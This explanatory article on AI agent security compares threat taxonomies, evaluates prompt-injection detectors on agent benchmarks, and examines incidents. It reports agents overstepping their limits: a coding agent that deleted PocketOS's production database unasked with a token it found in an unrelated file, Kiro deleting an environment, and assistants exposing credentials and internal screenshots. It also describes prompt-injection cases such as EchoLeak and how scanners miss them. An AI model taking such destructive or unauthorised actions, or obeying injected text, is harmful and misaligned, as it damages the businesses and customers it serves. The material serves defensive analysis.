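In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, written for the data security company Cyera in June, Eisner (2026) argued that OWASP's agentic framework largely assumes an attacker, and so does not apply when an agent causes harm while trying to help. Five weeks later, in *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026), Cyera acknowledged that OWASP's Rogue Agents category covers an agent whose behaviour drifts without an attacker controlling it, but maintained that such failures remain "edge cases inside a threat model built around adversaries". It also argued that all seven of Microsoft's new categories assume an attacker.

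Cyera is right that Microsoft's update leaves out harm that agents cause without an attacker. The closest it comes is disclosure of an agent's tools and rules, which an agent might reveal to an innocent user, but the harm Microsoft describes begins when an attacker exploits the information. This emphasis follows from Microsoft's evidence, a year of work by its red team. The team imitates attackers, so it would learn little about what agents do when nobody attacks them. The original taxonomy was broader, and Eisner credits it with covering misalignment and planning errors. Cyera's criticism also applies to ATLAS, but ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' techniques, so leaving out accidents is hardly a fault.

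Eight of Sotiropoulos's ten examples for OWASP's agentic list need an attacker, which supports Cyera, but some of the list's entries are broader than their examples. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* explains that tool misuse can also result from misalignment or ambiguous instructions, and describes a company that shut down its AI ordering system after the agent misused its authorised tools without having been hacked.

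Even the Rogue Agents entry is unclear about whether an attacker must be involved. Sotiropoulos's presentation defines these agents in one place as "compromised or malicious" and in another as "misaligned or compromised". The agent that deleted the database is the entry's main example, but it hardly qualifies under the first definition. *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from the software security company Snyk, uses the narrower definition but focuses on what an agent does after its behaviour starts to drift, rather than on the intrusion that may have caused the drift.

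Snyk's fictional example also shows that the attacker may matter little. An agent that indexes company documents reads a planted memo that looks like ordinary advice from another team to favour frequently opened documents. The agent gradually applies this advice to everything and pushes rarely opened security warnings out of the search results. Investigators find no malicious code and no broken rule. The agent could have made the same mistake if a colleague had written the memo in good faith, and there would have been even less reason for a scanner to flag it.

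Cyera's criticism is weakest on Excessive Agency, an entry on OWASP's LLM list that neither of Cyera's articles mentions. OWASP's definition explicitly covers failures with any cause, and the entry now ranks third on that list. So OWASP does take failures without an attacker seriously, but a security team that reads only the agentic list could easily think otherwise.

Cyera argues that a company cannot fully control an agent's tools, identity or interpretation of its task without giving up the autonomy that makes it useful, so the company should concentrate on limiting the data the agent can reach. Cyera also has a commercial reason to prefer this solution, because it sells products that limit agents' access to data. Limiting data would protect a customer database, but it would not stop the invoice agent from renewing a subscription, which requires no sensitive data. OWASP's email example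 shows that developers can restrict tools and permissions without making an agent useless.

### How vendors now describe the risk

OpenAI's August 2026 guide avoids much of this dispute by grouping attacks and failures together. It lists eight classes and gives a condition for companies to test in each. For prompt injection, a company should check that untrusted content cannot authorise a sensitive action. For tool misuse and excessive agency, it should check that the agent's actions stay within its task. The other classes are:

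- abuse of identity and delegated authority
- supply-chain compromise
- poisoned context and memory
- disclosure of sensitive data
- runaway or cascading execution
- tampering with controls and audit records

Most of these tests concern what the agent can do, regardless of who or what caused the problem. If the invoice agent cannot make a new commitment without approval, the company does not need to know whether a forged email or the agent's reasoning prompted the attempt. The guide presents the classes as examples and does not formally map them to the other lists.

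Security vendors have also begun to discuss failures without an attacker. When SentinelOne announced its new agent security product, it said an approved agent going off course was as likely a source of risk as an attacker, Help Net Security reports. Its chief product officer, Chris Corde, called unintended behaviour an "equal if not more prominent" risk. The announcement includes no figures for either comparison. Cyera reports 219 such incidents in a sample of 500 cases, but that count doesn't measure how often approved agents fail compared with how often attackers succeed.

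The products have changed less than the language used to describe them. SentinelOne says its product blocks prompt injection, jailbreaks, stolen credentials and poisoned tools before an action runs. The software can still stop an agent that departs from its request only if it recognises that something is wrong. CrowdStrike (2026) warns of what happens when "autonomy outpaces authority", but it describes its detection feature as finding attacks on agents and malicious agent behaviour, neither of which covers a mistaken renewal by an agent.

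The same problem affects claims that a product covers an OWASP list. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* matches the company's Prisma AIRS suite to all ten entries. It explains that, for Rogue Agents, the threat may be the agent itself, whether an attacker compromised it or errors accumulated. But the suite's runtime detection for this entry looks for connections to attackers' servers and for malicious code, and the invoice agent's renewal would involve neither. The guide also recommends limiting the agent's privileges and watching for behaviour that does not fit its role. Those controls could help only if someone has specified that the role excludes new contracts.

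A buyer should therefore ask a vendor to show that its product covers Rogue Agents in a test where the agent has a valid credential and there is no hostile text or malicious code. A product that relies on finding an attacker will fail this test.

The table below compares the main types of control against each threat model. Discovery matters in every row, because a company cannot protect an agent or application it does not know about.

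| Threat model | Prompt and output scanning | Component scanning | Identity and permission controls | Runtime action control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee pastes secrets into a chatbot | Main control: can detect and remove secrets before they leave | Not relevant | Limit which secrets the employee can see | Can block uploads to unapproved services |
| Outsider sends hostile prompts to an application | Can block attacks it recognises | Not relevant | Limit the data and functions behind the application | Can block harmful tool calls |
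| Attacker poisons a model file, MCP server or skill | Can catch some hostile tool descriptions and outputs | Main control before installation; must be repeated after changes | Limit what the component can reach | Can block unapproved servers and actions |
| Attacker hijacks an agent through content it reads | Can catch some hostile content | Helps only if a component contains the hostile text | Limit what the hijacked agent can do | Can block an action even if the scanner missed the text |
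| Approved agent exceeds its task without an attacker | No hostile text to find, though it may catch sensitive data leaving | No malicious component to find | Remove unnecessary permissions, but not those the task requires | Main control, if it can tell that an action falls outside the task |

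## How do scanners find malicious text, and how often do they fail?

A scanner is useful to the invoice agent only if it flags a hostile email before the model reads it and lets ordinary invoices through. If it misses the email, the agent may pay a fraudster, and wrongly flagging an invoice delays a supplier's payment until somebody reviews it. Vendors tend to advertise one figure for each kind of error, but both figures depend heavily on the kind of text scanned. A scanner that does very well on emails can do very badly on the records that an agent's tools return.

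### One tool output on its way through a scanner

Suppose the invoice agent requests the newest message in the accounts mailbox, and the mail server returns one containing a hidden instruction. Check Point AI Guardrails, the new name for Lakera Guard, runs outside the model and can scan the message only if something sends it over. Usually the harness holds the message back and sends the scanner a copy labeled with its source. According to Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations*, the product treats the developer's instructions as trusted and does not screen them, but treats anything a tool returns as untrusted. A gateway can also send text to the scanner, in place of the harness. Bifrost's gateway holds a model's answer until it is complete, has Check Point's service screen it, and then blocks, redacts or releases it.

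The scanner checks only the latest exchange in each request. Earlier messages are included as context, on the assumption that the harness had them scanned when they were new. If the harness skips a scan, no later request will check the messages that were missed.

Scanners also check tool outputs only if the customer has turned that check on. Microsoft's scanner, Prompt Shields, can look for hidden instructions in both user prompts and tool outputs. In mid-2026, Microsoft still listed tool output scanning as a preview feature, and it covered only agents built in Microsoft's own agent service. A company could therefore have Prompt Shields running without scanning the emails its agent receives.

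Prompt Shields accepts at most 10,000 characters per prompt, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, so the gateway maker TrueFoundry splits longer text into pieces of up to 9,500 characters, at paragraph breaks where possible. It blocks the whole request if Prompt Shields flags any piece, so a long email has several chances to cause a false alarm. Harmless text can also look malicious when it is cut off. Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint* gives the example of a scanner checking an answer while the model is still writing it. The scanner flags "I like to kill" before the model continues with "time by playing video games".

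Many scanners then score each piece with a classifier, a small language model that outputs a number instead of text. Its developers train it on examples of attacks and harmless text until attacks score near 1 and harmless text scores near 0. The classifier learns whatever happens to distinguish the two groups in its examples, so nobody has to write down what an attack looks like.

Others use a judge, a general-purpose language model that is asked, for example, whether an email tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. A judge can take the user's request into account, but it is larger and slower. It also has to read the same untrusted text as the agent, and earlier research cited in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a paper on authorising agents' actions, showed that such text can manipulate the judge too.

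The scanner compares the score with a threshold, and the customer decides how strict that threshold is. Lakera's *Policies* describes four levels. At L1, the product flags only detections made with very high confidence, with few or no false alarms. At L4, which Lakera labels "Paranoid", it flags nearly anything suspicious. L4 is the default, and Lakera warns that the default policy will probably flag too much for production use.

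AI Guardrails reports what it finds and leaves the response to the customer's software. In one of Lakera's examples, a tool returns a customer record that contains a US social security number and an instruction to email all customer data to an outside address. The scanner flags the record for both a prompt attack and a social security number. The customer's software can then pass the record on, mask the number, drop the record or ask a person. Lakera's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* suggests blocking high-confidence threats immediately and asking the user about less serious ones.

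A customer can also run the product in Detect mode, which logs findings but always reports the text as not flagged. Lakera recommends starting in this mode to learn how many false alarms to expect. The product doesn't protect the customer from attacks until someone switches the mode.

### Patterns for secrets and personal data

Confidential data is often easier to find than an attack. A card number has a fixed format, so software can search for the pattern without interpreting the text around it. Lakera's *Data Leakage Prevention* lists the formats the company's product recognises. The product also checks card numbers with a checksum test called the Luhn algorithm. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. The number 4111-1111-1111-1111 gives 30 and passes,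 while 4111-1111-1111-1112 gives 31, so the product ignores it. The test rules out nine in ten random numbers, including most 16-digit order numbers.

Strict formats also cause misses. Lakera's examples of what the product does not recognise include a Swiss phone number, addresses in Zurich and Tokyo, and a social security number typed without dashes or spaces. Lakera deliberately kept the phone format narrow to reduce false alarms. A European company would get little use from the phone and address detectors.

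Palo Alto Networks' *Use Cases*, part of the documentation for Prisma AIRS, includes a sample text containing a bank's routing number, an 11-digit account number and a password. Prisma AIRS masks both numbers but mislabels the account number as a German tax number and a Brazilian national ID. It leaves the password readable, even though the words "password is" come directly before it. The wrong labels do no harm here because the account number is masked anyway. Missing the password is more serious because anyone who reads it may be able to get into a system.

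A password in an ordinary sentence has no fixed format to search for. Cloudflare, which also sells AI security, offers pattern matching for identifiers with a predictable format and a language model for personal data in ordinary sentences. The model can recognise more, but like other classifiers, it can make mistakes.

The company also has to decide what the scanner should do with the data it finds. Nearly every invoice contains a bank account number, and if the scanner masks it, the invoice agent cannot pay the invoice. The company therefore has to allow account numbers in incoming invoices and outgoing payments, and scan for them everywhere else.

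### Fifteen detectors on text that agents read

Companies often choose a scanner by its score on a public benchmark. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examines whether those scores predict how a scanner will behave inside an agent. Liu tested fifteen publicly released detectors, most with fewer than 400 million parameters, and two judges built on general-purpose models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The study did not include closed commercial detectors. One of the fifteen, ProtectAI v2, is an open model from a company that Palo Alto Networks later bought, but its results do not show how well Palo Alto's own product, Prisma AIRS, works.

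Liu measured false alarms on tool outputs known to be harmless. The outputs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat tasks that includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or any attack, and recorded the 339 outputs that the tools returned across 97 tasks. Any output that a scanner flagged was therefore a false alarm.

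To produce hostile outputs, Liu planted AgentDojo's own attacks in the places where an outsider could write, then ran the same calls again. Liu counted any output that differed from the clean version as injected. Liu had first tried searching for the attack text, but AgentDojo rewraps long text when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output with one of the attacks as harmless.

A second agent benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Its 675 tasks gave another 1,533 harmless outputs. It has no attacks, so Liu inserted some from another benchmark, InjecAgent, into product names, which a marketplace seller could write. BIPIA, the last of the three benchmarks, contains emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted. Its text resembles what a tool might fetch but isn't formatted as tool output.

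Liu then set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of a benchmark's harmless items, and measured its detection rate at that setting. Comparing detectors at a low false-positive rate makes sense because an agent reads far more harmless text than hostile text. The method slightly favours the detectors, since a company has to choose its threshold before it knows what text its detector will see.

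The table gives Liu's results for seven of the detectors and both judges. A task counts as stopped if the scanner, at the default threshold, flags at least one of the task's harmless outputs.

| Detector or judge | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | Harmless τ-bench tasks stopped | Detection on AgentDojo | Detection on τ-bench | Detection on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
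| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 6.7% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | Not reported | 9.6% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
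| Judge (Qwen, 7 billion parameters) | Not reported | 9.0% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |

In Liu's tests of fifteen detectors, PIGuard caught 95.1 per cent of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark, more than any other detector, but only 2.1 per cent of those in AgentDojo, where it ranked third-worst. In 2025 Mozilla.ai compared nine open scanners on BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. That conclusion would be a poor guide for a company choosing a scanner for an agent like AgentDojo's.

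At its default threshold, PIGuard flags 73.1 per cent of AgentDojo's attacks, but it also flags 20 per cent of the harmless outputs in the same test. One task asks the agent to change a password, and the password tool returns a short confirmation that the password has been updated. PIGuard scores this confirmation 1.00. Because harmless outputs can score this high, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes PIGuard miss attacks.

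ProtectAI v2 also raises far more false alarms on some kinds of text than on others. It flags 0.5 per cent of ordinary web pages and 1.2 per cent of business emails, which would look acceptable in a trial on office documents. But it flags 30.1 per cent of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, enough to stop 69.1 per cent of the tasks.

Detectors' false-alarm rates carry over from one agent to another better than their detection rates do. Liu ranked the detectors on each benchmark and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was 0.67 for false alarms but only 0.28 for detection. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, the correlation for detection was 0.01. A company can also measure false alarms on its own agent's past outputs without collecting attacks.

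### Why the training inputs matter

Liu attributes these results to the form of each detector's training text. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 complete emails, tables and programming answers from BIPIA, some with attacks and some without. The 95.1 per cent in Liu's main results covers only BIPIA attacks that were not in that data, so PIGuard had not memorised them. Adding BIPIA's other attacks, many of which were in the data, raised the rate only to 97.9 per cent. But the emails around the attacks were of the same kind as those in the training data, which contains 31 per cent of BIPIA's clean emails word for word.

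Liu used 62 InjecAgent attacks in τ-bench. PIGuard's training data contains 53 of them, but only as short prompts, never inside a tool output. When Liu placed the attacks in product names, PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of the outputs with an attack it had trained on and 55.8 per cent of those with an attack it had not. Training on the words of an attack did not help PIGuard detect them in an unfamiliar setting.

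By contrast, Liu found no attacks from any of the benchmarks in the relevant parts of Horizon-Labs's training data. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with instructions planted in them, and it ranked first on both agent benchmarks.

There is good evidence that memorising attacks is not enough, although only nine of the InjecAgent attacks were new to PIGuard. The evidence that detectors work because they were trained on agent-style inputs is weaker. Sheltron's developers also report training on such inputs, yet it catches only 20.1 per cent of AgentDojo's injections. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 catches 69.4 per cent, and its documentation mentions no such training. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough data for an audit, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess for the other thirteen detectors.

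Other results support the view that format matters. AgentDojo's tool outputs attach a field name to each value, such as "message" before the text of a confirmation. When Liu removed these names, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0 to 6.7 per cent, and it still caught about as many attacks. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text. Labelling τ-bench's outputs as tool outputs, instead of leaving the source unspecified, cut its false-positive rate from 85.6 to 4.4 per cent. A company that knows about these changes can make them for free. But removing the field names did not make PIGuard a good match for AgentDojo, and it still caught only 3 per cent of the injections at the 1 per cent setting.

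Although the judges knew what the user had asked for and did not have to learn from examples of attacks, they caught fewer injections on the agent benchmarks than Horizon-Labs did. They also missed nearly all attacks of some kinds. On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught 61 to 69 per cent of attacks involving code but only 1 per cent of those that changed how the model answered the user's own question. Liu had asked it only about unwanted actions and tasks, and did not try other wordings, so a better question might have helped it catch more of these.

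### What a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means in practice

Even the best of these detectors would create a lot of work. Suppose a company's agents receive 100,000 tool outputs a day, 100 of which contain an injection, and its scanner has Horizon-Labs's detection rate on AgentDojo, 82.2 per cent, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Each day the scanner would catch about 82 injections, miss about 18, and flag about 1,000 harmless outputs.

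- The scanner catches about 82 of the 100 injected outputs and misses about 18.
- It wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 harmless outputs, which is 999.
- It therefore raises about 1,081 alarms, of which 82 are real, or one in 13.

At two minutes per alarm, one person would need 36 hours to check a day's alarms. People who find nothing wrong twelve times out of thirteen also tend to check the next alarm less carefully. The share of alarms that are real falls as attacks get rarer. With 10 injected outputs a day instead of 100, only about one alarm in 120 would be real.

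False alarms also add up within a task. If a scanner wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless tool outputs and its errors are independent, the chance that ten harmless outputs all pass is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4 per cent. The scanner would therefore wrongly stop about 9.6 per cent of harmless tasks that need ten tool outputs.

In practice, false alarms are probably not independent. PIGuard flagged 29.5 per cent of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, and tasks had about three and a half outputs each. Independent false alarms at that rate would have stopped roughly 70 per cent of tasks, but PIGuard would have stopped 59.8 per cent. A likely reason is that some kinds of output set off the scanner repeatedly while others never do. Fewer tasks fail overall as a result, but a scanner that flags a password confirmation will flag it every time, and nobody will be able to finish that task until someone adds an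 exception.

Lakera says its customers typically see fewer than 0.5 per cent false positives at production scale after calibration, and its evaluation guide gives about 0.1 per cent as the mark of a successful trial. If detection stayed at 82.2 per cent, lowering the false positive rate in the example above from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would make about one alarm in seven real, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent would make nearly one in two real. Detection may fall, however, because a threshold that prevents more false alarms usually lets more attacks through.

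Calibration also takes data, and Lakera recommends around 6,000 representative samples. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a set of that size would produce about six false alarms, too few to measure the rate precisely. Lakera's *Prompt Defense* describes the product's detection models as optimised for conversational uses. Given Liu's results, a company that uses agents would probably get a better sample from tool outputs than from chats.

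### Attackers who adapt

Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds because the attacks came from public benchmarks, and a detector catches a smaller share of attacks adapted to evade it.

EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, is an early example of a scanner failing in a widely used product. Aim Security disclosed the attack in June 2025. The email's hidden instructions got past a classifier Microsoft had in place to catch them, and the attack worked without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

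The classifier was one of several protections that failed in EchoLeak. The damage was possible because Copilot could read the victim's files and send information out. A better classifier might have stopped that particular email, but removing Copilot's ability to send information out would have stopped the leak whatever the email contained.

### The case for scanning anyway

Vendors can reasonably answer much of this by saying that a scanner is cheap and quick to add, and that the company does not have to retrain its model or redesign its agent. A sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* prices Prompt Shields at $0.38 per 1,000 text records of up to 1,000 characters each, so scanning 100,000 tool outputs of 2,000 characters each day would cost $76. Lakera targets less than 150 milliseconds for a typical request. If it meets that target, scanning ten outputs would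 add at most 1.5 seconds to a task. The staff time spent on false alarms would cost far more than the scanning.

Scanners also prevent harm. Many attackers reuse known attacks, and a scanner that catches four in five of these greatly reduces the agent's exposure. Pattern matching catches card numbers that an employee pastes into a chatbot, since the employee isn't trying to evade it. Vendors can also respond quickly to new attacks. Lakera says it updates its detectors daily, which is much faster than a company could retrain a model.

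Vendors don't promise complete protection in their manuals either. In *Now Assist Guardian*, ServiceNow warns customers that its language-model scanner may not identify every injection attempt. Lakera says its prompt defence works best alongside other safeguards, and recommends keeping control of sensitive data outside the model where possible. Liu similarly calls a detector a filter to combine with other defences. These claims are more modest than some of the advertising, and a company that takes the manuals seriously will not give an agent extra permissions just because it has bought a scanner.

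A scanner can also improve if it has a narrower job. Engineers at Uber built one that checks whether a request fits a particular agent's purpose, using descriptions of what the agent should accept and refuse. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that this scanner wrongly approved 4.7 per cent of the requests and answers it should have blocked, compared with 25.0 per cent for a generic language-model scanner. It caught 93.5 per cent of requests outside the agent's purpose, up from 57.3 per cent. But the test covered only attackers who type to the agent directly, not indirect injection, and the scanner does not inspect the agent's actions between the request and the final answer.

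Even a perfect injection scanner would miss some of the most dangerous emails the invoice agent could receive. Lakera's product flags text that tries to manipulate or override a model, and the company explicitly excludes requests that are harmful only in a particular context. An email giving a supplier's new bank details contains no such manipulation, and accounts departments receive genuine ones all the time. A fraudulent email may have identical wording and differ only in who sent it and whether the supplier really has a new account.

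## How does an agent cause harm when no one attacks it?

An agent can do damage even when nobody involved means any harm. The user makes an ordinary request, the files and error messages the agent reads are accurate, and other systems accept the agent's credential because it is valid. Only the agent's action is wrong, so even a scanner that caught every attack would not stop it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

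PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The next day, the founder described the incident (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing.
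2. It ran into a credential mismatch, and settled on deleting a storage volume as the way to fix it. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To delete the volume, it needed a credential for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS. It searched for one and found a token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's system accepted the token and carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

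The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

A text scanner would have had very little to flag, because the task and the error were both harmless. A scanner that also looks for secrets might have noticed the token when the agent opened the file, but coding agents handle tokens all the time, and an alert would not have shown that a deletion was coming. The request was a well-formed command with a valid token. According to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, the company's system treated the request as it would have treated a command from a customer's own deployment script.

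On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, so the backups had apparently been deleted too, and PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

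PocketOS did get its data back within days, as it and its provider, Railway, confirmed to 6abc in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway keeps off-site backups in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has set up any. PocketOS was lucky, because it did not know that Railway had a copy.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is weaker evidence than Crane's term "confession" suggests, because a model asked to explain an action produces a plausible account from the record of the session, which may not match what caused the action. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands. That rule was about git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, so read literally it did not cover a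 cloud volume. Crane concludes that instructions in a prompt are only advice, and that the systems an agent calls have to enforce the limits.

### What the token allowed

Crane and Railway blame each other for a good deal, but they agree that the agent found the token in a file on the user's machine. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access", which suggests that PocketOS had given it that access, but Crane and Railway are the better sources. A narrower account for the agent would have solved the problem if PocketOS had granted the access, but it would not have helped on its own because the agent picked up a token meant for something else.

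Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane says every token has full power over everything, and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab says Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project, or a single environment such as staging, but this token covered the whole account. He concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

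Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, so Crane's claim is too sweeping. But the limits Abdelwahab lists only restrict where these tokens work, not what they can do there. If PocketOS needed to manage domains in production, even the narrowest of these tokens would have had to cover production, and might still have allowed someone to delete a volume there. So it still makes sense for Crane to ask for tokens limited to particular operations.

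### An outage at Amazon and a file of passwords

In December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, went down for about 13 hours. The Financial Times attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to Reuters' summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Gizmodo reported that Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes, but this time it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. A senior AWS employee quoted by The Decoder called such outages small but entirely foreseeable.

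Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, "not AI". It said that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. The outage affected one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage. A spokesperson said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

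These two explanations are easier to reconcile than Amazon's tone implies. The role made the deletion possible, and the newspaper's sources explain why it happened. Amazon does not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro made the change. Its remedy is mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to production. This fits its diagnosis and would restrain a careless engineer as well as an agent.

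In the third case, a coding assistant exposed credentials but deleted nothing. A quality engineer had told it to examine some proposed software changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to an access token in a configuration file. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* reports that the assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it collected all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs read, often including passwords) and exposed more credentials.

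NordLayer found this with a product it sells for monitoring employees' AI tools, and it has not named the company involved. The case is still believable because so little had to go wrong. When an agent's model runs on someone else's servers, whatever the agent reads leaves the company as part of the prompt. A scanner could have helped, since it can look for passwords and tokens, but it would have had to check the files the agent read as well as what the engineer typed.

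### Four causes

These incidents have four causes that call for different remedies, although a single incident can have several of them.

Excess permission means a credential allows more than the job requires. The PocketOS token was for managing domains but could delete a database. A company can fix this by issuing a credential with fewer permissions, without knowing what the agent will do.

An agent with modest permissions can also use any stronger credential it finds, and coding tools can save new credentials in project files. Claude Code asks before running a command, and if the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the tool saves the exact command in a settings file, along with any password it contains. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 real secrets in copies of this file published on the code-sharing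 site GitHub. Software that searches code for secrets often misses such passwords because they have no fixed format. Even if nobody publishes the file, it stays in the project folder, where the next agent can read it.

An agent can also cause harm by combining steps that are each permitted. GitHub lets people attach images to a proposed code change in the browser, but coding agents work from the command line, which lacks that function. When developers asked agents to prove that a fix to a screen worked, some agents took screenshots, created a public repository, uploaded the images there and linked to them. The research firm Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published this way (Help Net Security, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, 2026). Some showed customers' billing records. At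 one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

A developer is allowed to take a screenshot of an internal page and to create a public repository, so a check on either step alone would find nothing wrong. The harm comes from putting the screenshot in the repository. In 93 per cent of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, outside the company's GitHub organisation, where its security team was unlikely to see them.

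The last cause is the lack of a pause before an irreversible action. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to change their minds after deleting a volume through its website, but deletion requests sent by software took effect at once. *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, is about another customer whose volume disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window did not apply to requests sent by software. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the window to those requests.

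A delay like this is attractive because nobody has to judge whether the deletion is right. It also limits the damage when one mistake leads to another. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer interviewed in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), points out that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. But a delay doesn't help with leaks, because nobody can recall an image that strangers have already downloaded. Leaks need a check before the action, such as a person's approval, which has its own problems.

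The table shows which causes played a part in each case.

| Case | Excess permission | Credential within reach | Permitted steps that combined | No pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Token covered the whole account | Token lay in an unrelated file | No; the deletion alone did the damage | Railway deleted the volume at once |
| AWS | Role was broader than intended | Not reported | Not reported | The usual two approvals reportedly did not apply |
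| NordLayer's case | Not the main problem | One file held credentials for several systems | Reading the file also sent it to an outside service | Nothing held back the prompt |
| Screenshots on GitHub | Not the main problem | Agents used developers' own GitHub accounts | Taking screenshots and creating a public repository | Agents published without review |

### Cyera's count of incidents

A few well-documented cases cannot show how common such failures are. Cyera, the data security company that criticised OWASP's threat lists for neglecting failures without an attacker, has made the largest attempt to count them. In Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 as real incidents relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm without an attacker. They classified 137 incidents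 as real damage, such as broken systems or lost money, and 65 of those were deletions of data or code.

The records came from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and user reports. Halamish and Tokarev used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, and people then reviewed the results. This is a sensible way to get through 7,000 records, but Halamish and Tokarev do not report how often the reviewers disagreed with the model's output, or how many relevant records the model removed before anyone saw them.

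The figures also do not add up. The study has three main categories:

- 59 incidents of poor access control or bypassed safeguards
- 22 of exposed data
- 137 of real damage

The category counts total 218, which matches neither the 188 incidents without an attacker nor the 344 verified ones. Some incidents may belong to two categories, or the categories may include some attacks, but the study contains no explanation. Its chart shows 69 deletions and 10 cases of financial harm, while its text gives 65 and 19. These discrepancies are too small to change the main pattern, but the exact shares are uncertain.

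Some of the incidents are also poor examples of harm caused by an agent. The study lists 3.7 million customer records from the Sears chatbot as exposed data, but it describes the database that held them as publicly accessible. A person can leave a database open without any agent. Other examples rest on one user's complaint. In one, a user said that Claude Code, told to close only a single cryptocurrency position, moved about 1,446 dollar-linked tokens into another trading account.

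Even the PocketOS case shows how errors get into such data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, records that the agent deleted all the backups. Halamish and Tokarev also say it deleted the database and then the backups, but do not mention that Railway had recovered everything a month before they published.

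A larger problem is that people report dramatic failures, such as a deleted database, while wrong figures entered by an agent may never be noticed, as the study acknowledges. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so the count can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from that December, which they attribute to companies letting coding agents work unattended. They may well be right, but by then more people were also using these agents, and more journalists were looking for stories about them.

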